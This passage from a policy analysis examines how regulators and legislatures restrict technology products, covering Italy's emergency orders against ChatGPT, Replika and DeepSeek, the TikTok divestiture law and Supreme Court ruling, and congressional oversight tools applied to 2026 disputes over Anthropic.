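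Colla did not need to reach OpenAI's other nine arguments, so she did not rule on whether ChatGPT had broken privacy law. The 2023 ban was not before her. She mentioned an exception in Article 66 of the GDPR that lets a national authority take urgent measures even when another country's regulator has the lead. The Garante could therefore still halt ChatGPT in an emergency, but now for at most three months, a limit its 2023 order did not have. In March it said it needed to read her reasoning before deciding whether to appeal.

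### Replika waits longer

Replika is a chatbot that plays a friend, therapist or romantic partner. The Garante halted it eight weeks before it halted ChatGPT, and the danger was more concrete. Journalists who tested the app had found that it gave children unsuitable replies. The Garante confirmed that new users had to give only a name, an email address and their gender, and that the chatbot carried on even when a user said they were a minor. Reviewers in the app stores had complained of sexual content.

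The Garante acted without first hearing Luka, the American company that develops Replika. Luka blocked Italian users but waited far longer than OpenAI for a meeting. The dates come from the two companies' case files, including the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

| Days after the order | OpenAI | Luka |
|---|---|---|
| Company writes to the Garante | 4 | 29 |
| Company asks it to lift the ban | 7 | 57 |
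| Meeting or hearing | 6 | 118 |
| Garante sets conditions for lifting the ban | 12 | 140 |
| Company reports that it has met them | 29 | 162 |

Luka was slower to write, but that explains only part of the difference, because two more months passed between its request to lift the ban and the hearing. The ban on ChatGPT was also world news, unlike the one on Replika. A statutory deadline for the hearing, like California's 21 days, would have given the smaller company roughly the same treatment as the larger one.

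The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, and Luka has challenged the decision in court. Luka had told the Garante in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands. If a judge accepts that, Luka could make much the same argument that OpenAI used to win its case.

### DeepSeek denies that the law applies

In January 2025 the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It gave them twenty days to answer. Within two days, they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply wholly insufficient and banned them from processing Italian users' data the same day.

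DeepSeek was thus the only one of the three with a chance to respond before the order, and it strengthened the case against itself by denying that it had to answer. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, even free ones, and Italians had been downloading the app for days. Given that denial, further questions would probably have achieved little.

The order against DeepSeek was harder to enforce. OpenAI and Luka had obeyed because they wanted European customers and could be fined, but DeepSeek had no office in the EU and little reason to fear an Italian prosecutor. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores around the time of the Garante's first letter. The app's disappearance stopped new downloads but did not remove copies that people already had. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes DeepSeek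 as "effectively excluded from the Italian market". That may be too strong, because Italy's consumer authority opened a separate case in June 2025 over DeepSeek's failure to warn users about false answers, and it would have had little reason to do so if nobody in Italy could reach the chatbot.

The Forum reported in March 2026 that the ban was still in force, more than 13 months after the Garante adopted it as an urgent and provisional measure.

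South Korea made more progress with DeepSeek than Italy did because it asked for less. In February 2025, its privacy commission recommended that the company suspend new downloads while it fixed its practices. DeepSeek, which had just appointed a local representative and admitted that it had neglected Korean privacy law, agreed. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to other companies without their consent. DeepSeek stopped sending what users typed and rewrote its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April, after about ten weeks. The weakness of this approach is that existing users kept their access and remained exposed during the talks, and the commission could only advise them not to enter personal information.

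### What the ChatGPT ban cost

Italy's ban on ChatGPT was sudden and affected one country, so economists could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In the first two working days after the ban, Italian output fell by about 50 percent relative to the other countries, then recovered. Data on Google searches and use of the Tor network suggest that it recovered because Italians quickly turned to tools that disguise a user's location.

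The drop lasted only two days. In a later version of the study, which used daily data on more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. It is therefore unclear whether the ban reduced Italian programming output overall.

Investors seem to have expected larger losses. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), by Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and colleagues, found that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI had returns about 9 percent lower during the ban than less exposed ones. Some of that gap may reflect fear of further Italian regulation rather than the loss of ChatGPT for four weeks. Both studies also date from when few firms had built ChatGPT into their operations, so a similar ban today would probably cause much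 larger losses.

Neither study measured the ban's benefits, such as keeping unsuitable replies from children. People who evaded the ban lost the protection it was supposed to give them.

### Do companies settle because courts are too slow?

The timing of OpenAI's two disputes supports this claim. The ban lasted 29 days, and OpenAI had 60 days to challenge it. When OpenAI sued over the fine, the judge granted a stay 37 days after scheduling a hearing on it, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full €15 million. At that pace, a stay of the ban would have come after ChatGPT was back online. The judgment on the fine took another year. OpenAI negotiated when its service was down and went to court when only money and a publicity campaign were at stake, as one would expect of a company that thinks judges are too slow to save a product.

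This explanation fits Replika's case less well. Luka's service was offline for at least 140 days, long enough for a judge to rule on a stay, yet the company apparently never asked for one. Italian judges can also suspend an order without waiting for a hearing. Both companies probably had other reasons not to sue. The conditions were fairly easy to meet, the companies would have struggled to defend having no effective age checks, and suing would have annoyed a regulator that was about to decide on a fine.

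The Garante has a strong case for acting quickly. Its ordinary investigation of OpenAI took 19 months and ended in a fine that a court annulled, while its emergency order led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age gate within weeks. The Forum credits the ban with these changes and doubts OpenAI would have made them voluntarily. Personal data is also hard to remove from a model once a developer has trained on it, so delay can do lasting harm.

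That argument justifies acting quickly more than it justifies acting without first hearing from OpenAI. The Garante could have sent OpenAI its findings on 23 March, allowed a week for a reply, and issued a better order on the same date. It sent its first detailed questions on 4 April, five days after the ban. It has also dealt more slowly with similar risks. In July 2026 it fined Character.AI, whose chatbots are open to minors, €158,000 after an investigation that found weak age checks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

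Ireland's regulator has shown that an authority can involve a judge from the start. In August 2024 it made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop X, the social network, from using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok chatbot. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. But X had an Irish office and much to lose in Europe, so a court summons mattered much more to it than it would have to DeepSeek.

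## What legislatures can do: the TikTok law, reports to Congress and expiry dates

In April 2024 the U.S. Congress restricted a product directly instead of leaving the decision to an official. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American operation or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. TikTok is not a chatbot, but it chooses videos with an algorithm that learns from each user's behaviour. China's possible influence over that algorithm was one of the government's reasons for the law.

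The executive branch had already tried for almost four years to restrict TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump used sanctions law to prohibit dealings with the app, but federal courts blocked the ban before it took effect because it exceeded his powers. The judges relied partly on the exemption for informational materials that Legion LegalTech later invoked over Claude. Trump also ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's U.S. operations. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the D.C. Circuit paused ByteDance's lawsuit over that order so that the Biden administration could negotiate, and officials eventually decided that ByteDance's proposed safeguards were inadequate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-417* explains that the United States had long restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters but still had no law dealing with a hostile state's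 control over an app.

### One named company and a test for others

The Act, reproduced in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating a "foreign adversary controlled application" in the United States. Users commit no offence. The maximum fine is $5,000 for each American user who gets the app because of a violation, so a company that kept serving all 170 million TikTok users could be fined up to $850 billion.

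Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the law itself, so no official had to find them dangerous. This made the ban harder to challenge, because the arbitrary-and-capricious test applies to agencies, not to Congress. TikTok had only constitutional arguments. One was that the law was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular target without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because it saw the forced sale as a protective measure. It had taken a similar view in 2018 of Congress's ban on using the Russian firm Kaspersky's software on federal computers. Congress could therefore probably exclude a named AI supplier, as long as members gave security reasons and avoided the kind of language Hegseth used about Anthropic.

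The President can add other apps if he finds that they pose a significant threat to national security. Three conditions limit this power:

- A company under the control of a foreign adversary (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) must operate the app. A 20 percent stake counts as control.
- The app must have more than a million monthly users.
- Users must be able to create accounts, post content and see what others have posted.

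The last condition probably excludes most chatbots. DeepSeek users exchange messages with a model, not with each other, though the government could point to any feature for sharing conversations. Congress would probably have to amend the Act before the government could use this procedure against a foreign AI model.

Before designating an app, the President must publish a notice of the proposal. At least 30 days before the designation, he must also send Congress a public report, with a classified annex, that describes the specific danger and lists what the owner would have to sell. The ban starts 270 days after the designation.

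Only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge. Opponents had 165 days from enactment to contest the Act, and they have 90 days to contest any later decision under it. The ban on TikTok began on day 270, so any lawsuit against the Act had to start at least 105 days earlier. The courts could therefore rule before TikTok lost anything, whereas Anthropic could argue its case only after it had lost its customers. A delay of 270 days would be far too long for a flaw that gives attackers working code, but it suits a danger that grows slowly, such as a foreign state's collection of personal data.

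### *TikTok v. Garland*

TikTok, ByteDance and groups of users sued under the First Amendment, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against them in December 2024. They asked the Supreme Court for an emergency injunction, but the justices took the whole case instead, as the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* explains. The Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and ruled without dissent on 17 January, two days before the ban took effect.

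The Act's chances in court depended heavily on the level of scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the Act. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that stopping China from collecting Americans' data has nothing to do with what people say on TikTok.

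The government also feared that China would use the algorithm to change what Americans see without their noticing. Restricting the app for that reason comes much closer to regulating content. The Court found that Congress would have passed the Act over data collection alone, so it did not decide whether a government may restrict a system because of how its owner shapes its output. That is the question most likely to arise with AI models. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad the Court had not endorsed the government's argument about manipulation, because the same choices can be described as covert manipulation or as editing.

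TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data because China had easier ways of getting such information. The Court gave "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions and required only that they be reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet used TikTok in this way. The Court also held that the government need not choose the option that restricts speech least. Hegseth, by contrast, had to find that no less intrusive measure would protect the Pentagon's systems, because Congress requires that finding from officials in the procurement statutes. The requirement does not apply when Congress itself passes a law.

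The justices were also reluctant to look for hidden motives in a law with "striking bipartisan support", citing votes of 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. The Senate vote is weaker evidence of that support than it looks, because senators were voting on a package that also included military aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan.

The government had filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The Court set it aside and ruled on the public record. Justice Gorsuch approved, because a party normally gets the chance to show that the evidence against it is untrue, and he suggested that Congress might consider how courts should handle classified evidence. The government could win without the classified evidence because it had spent years collecting evidence it could disclose. An official who restricts an AI system within hours of a tip will seldom have evidence that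 can be made public.

The Court stressed that a law against any other speaker would need its own analysis. Justice Gorsuch added that after "a fortnight" with the case he was less certain than he would have liked.

### A law the President did not enforce

Trump had asked the justices to delay the ban, but their opinion did not mention his request (Free Speech Center, *TikTok v. Garland*). Biden left enforcement to Trump (Tech Policy Press, *US Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Law That May Result in Ban*, 2025). TikTok shut itself down on the evening of 18 January and came back the next day, before many users had noticed (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025).

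On his first day in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the Act for 75 days. He extended the pause in April, June and September 2025. The Act allows one extension of up to 90 days, but only if the President certifies to Congress that a route to a sale exists, that the parties have made significant progress and that binding agreements are in place. Trump did not certify this. Attorney General Pam Bondi told Apple, Google and other companies in letters that they would not be liable for carrying TikTok, reasoning that the Act could not override the President's national-security powers. Apple and Google returned the app to their stores in February 2025.

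The Act says that the attorney general "shall pursue enforcement", but hardly anyone could make her do it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should not normally review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress can overcome that presumption with mandatory wording like the Act's, but a plaintiff still needs standing. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court refused to let two states sue over the government's failure to arrest more immigrants, and *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) generally stops individual members of Congress from suing on the ground that the executive has weakened their votes. TikTok could easily have shown an injury from enforcement, but it wanted enforcement paused.

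The dispute ended in a sale. On 25 September 2025 Trump declared that a proposed deal satisfied the Act, and the deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15 percent of a new American joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the Act's 20 percent threshold. It also licenses its algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American data. The Act rules out any cooperation with the former owner on operating a recommendation algorithm, so it is doubtful that the licence complies. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, raised this concern before the deal closed. But under the Act, the President decides whether a sale qualifies.

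In Trump's defence, the pause kept TikTok running for 170 million people, and the owner eventually gave up control, which is roughly what Congress wanted. An immediate shutdown might have destroyed the business before anyone could buy it. But TikTok operated for 368 days after the ban should have begun, under the ownership that Congress had called a security threat. If the threat was real, Americans remained exposed to it during that year. In theory, a later attorney general could also reject Bondi's assurances and try to collect fines from the companies.

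A legislature that wants its law enforced can give someone outside the executive branch, such as a state's attorney general, an express right to sue, although the state would still have to show a federal court how non-enforcement had injured it. A simpler option is to make officials report their inaction. An AI law could require government testers to send any finding of acute danger to the secretary and the relevant committees at the same time. The secretary would then have a few days to issue an order or explain in writing why not. Without that duty, legislators may never learn that officials had decided not to act.

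### What each tool can stop

Legislators have several ways to supervise an official who issues an order, but only some of these can end the order. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor.

| Tool | What it can stop | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to committees | Nothing, unless the law makes the official wait | Days | Members may not read it |
| Hearing | Nothing directly | Weeks | Witnesses can give vague answers |
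| Subpoena | Nothing directly, but it can produce documents | Weeks, or years if the official resists | Usually needs the majority's support |
| GAO audit | Nothing | Usually months | Arrives after a short order has ended |
| Spending limit | Enforcement of the order | Depends on the next funding bill | Often lasts only a year |
| Sunset | The order, or the power behind it | On a date fixed in advance | Renewal can become routine |
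| Resolution ending an emergency | Powers that depend on the emergency | Weeks at best | The President can veto it |

Congress once had a faster way to cancel an official's decision. For decades it wrote laws that let one or both chambers do so without the President's agreement, a power called the legislative veto. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had come from Kenya as a student and overstayed his visa. An immigration judge let him stay, but the House of Representatives voted to reverse that decision. The Court held that a vote that changes the legal rights of people outside Congress is legislation, so the Constitution requires both chambers to pass it and present it to the President, who may veto it. Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that Congress had put legislative vetoes in nearly 200 statutes to control powers it would otherwise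 not have given away.

Since *Chadha*, Congress has normally needed two-thirds of both chambers to cancel an order that the President supports. In March 2019 it passed a resolution to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed it and the House failed to override him. President Biden signed a similar resolution in April 2023, ending the Covid-19 emergency. Such a resolution would not have helped Anthropic, because neither the Pentagon's exclusion nor the June letter depended on a declared emergency. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress vote quickly to overturn new agency rules, but it excludes rules that apply only to particular parties, so it probably does not cover a letter to one company.

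Spending limits have a better record. Since December 2014, Congress has barred the Justice Department from using its funds to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let defendants ask a judge to halt prosecutions that broke this rule. Congress could likewise bar the Commerce Department from spending money to enforce an is-informed letter against an AI model for more than 30 days without a written finding. To veto that limit, the President would also have to veto the rest of the department's budget.

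Subpoenas are much weaker against an administration determined to resist them. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019 but did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

Expiry dates can fail as well, because officials may be able to use another power for the same purpose. The main export control statute expired in 2001, but presidents kept its controls in force for 17 years by declaring an emergency under sanctions law and renewing it every year.

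### What Congress did about Anthropic

In 2026, members of Congress questioned the exclusion of Anthropic and the June export letter, but by early December Congress had not changed the law behind either.

The June letter drew the quicker response, with four House members sending Lutnick their twelve questions six days after it took effect. Representative Don Beyer called the administration's approach "haphazard" (ARLnow, 2026, *Beyer calls Trump administration’s approach to AI ‘haphazard’ after advanced models pulled*), and lawmakers were still attacking an "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The administration had explained itself mainly through the press. Two days after the letter, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence,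 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). An official speaking to a reporter does not have to answer follow-up questions or produce evidence, though this may be a fair account of the government's view.

Lutnick eased the order on the day his answers to the House members were due, but his department's talks with Anthropic are a more likely reason than the members' letter. The July hearing had a clearer result. Kessler answered questions there about how his department had prepared its own letter, and no court had required the department to answer such questions.

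Congress responded to the Pentagon's exclusion through the annual defence bill, which in July included a ban on designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. Congress was receptive to the ban after a year of public disagreements with the Pentagon, which Field (2026) described in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that the two chambers had negotiated, 280 days after Hegseth signed the designation. Both courts had ruled by then.

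The July provision would bind the department only if it is in the version the President signs. Even then, the department could say that it was excluding a supplier because the supplier might control how a product works, which the D.C. Circuit accepted as a risk, and not because the supplier had declined a term. Judges would again have to decide which reason was the real one. A rule requiring the department to use ordinary procurement powers against domestic companies unless there is evidence of sabotage would be easier to apply.

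Meanwhile, senators accused the Commerce Department of the opposite fault, failing to restrict exports of AI chips to China. In July Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, demanded information about this under the 2018 export law (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026)). The law gives the chair and senior minority member of a responsible committee a right to information obtained under it. They could try to use the same right to get information about a future letter on an AI model, though the department might argue that its internal reasoning is not information it has "obtained".

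On 11 November lawmakers asked Commerce, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records about Nvidia chips that might reach China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They cited reports that officials knew of concerns about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of the chips, but did not stop the sales. They asked for written confirmation within six days and a briefing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) records a similar complaint by the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, that Commerce was not enforcing its own controls.

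A request to preserve records cannot stop a shipment, but it makes a later subpoena more useful. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so members who could only object to the June letter will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas. They may also pursue the AI bills that Lieu, Trahan and Beyer have published, though any not enacted by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse.

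### Reports and votes

A report to Congress can arrive within days, but it leaves the order in force. It has more effect if the statute specifies its contents, because a court can then treat an inadequate report as a legal defect, as Judge Lin did with the Pentagon's letters to committees. The AI Kill Switch Act has looser requirements for its report, so a judge would have much weaker grounds for finding one inadequate.

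Congress can vote to end an order, but since *Chadha* the President can usually block that with a veto. Under a sunset clause, an order might lapse after 90 days unless Congress passes a law to extend it. Either chamber can then end the order by doing nothing, and the President has to persuade both to keep it. This is very close to the one-chamber veto that the Court struck down in 1983, but it is constitutional because Congress may grant a power for a limited time. A justified order could still lapse because the chambers are in recess or fighting about something else. It would be safer to let the official renew an order once or twice with fresh evidence, and to require a vote only for restrictions that last several months. By then, legislators would have had time to study the danger.

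Secrecy makes reports less useful. A member of Congress who reads a classified account of a flaw in an AI model cannot show it to the engineers most likely to spot a mistake, and cannot tell voters why they opposed the order. But attackers could learn the method from a full public account. The TikTok Act pairs a public report with a classified annex, an approach that would work for most AI orders. The public report could name the model, the kind of danger, the number of successful tests and the milder measures that officials rejected, while the annex described the technique. Congress would also need someone to check the annex. Few members have the expertise, but the Government Accountability Office has technical staff and could borrow cleared engineers from the national laboratories, if the statute gave them access to the model as well as the documents.
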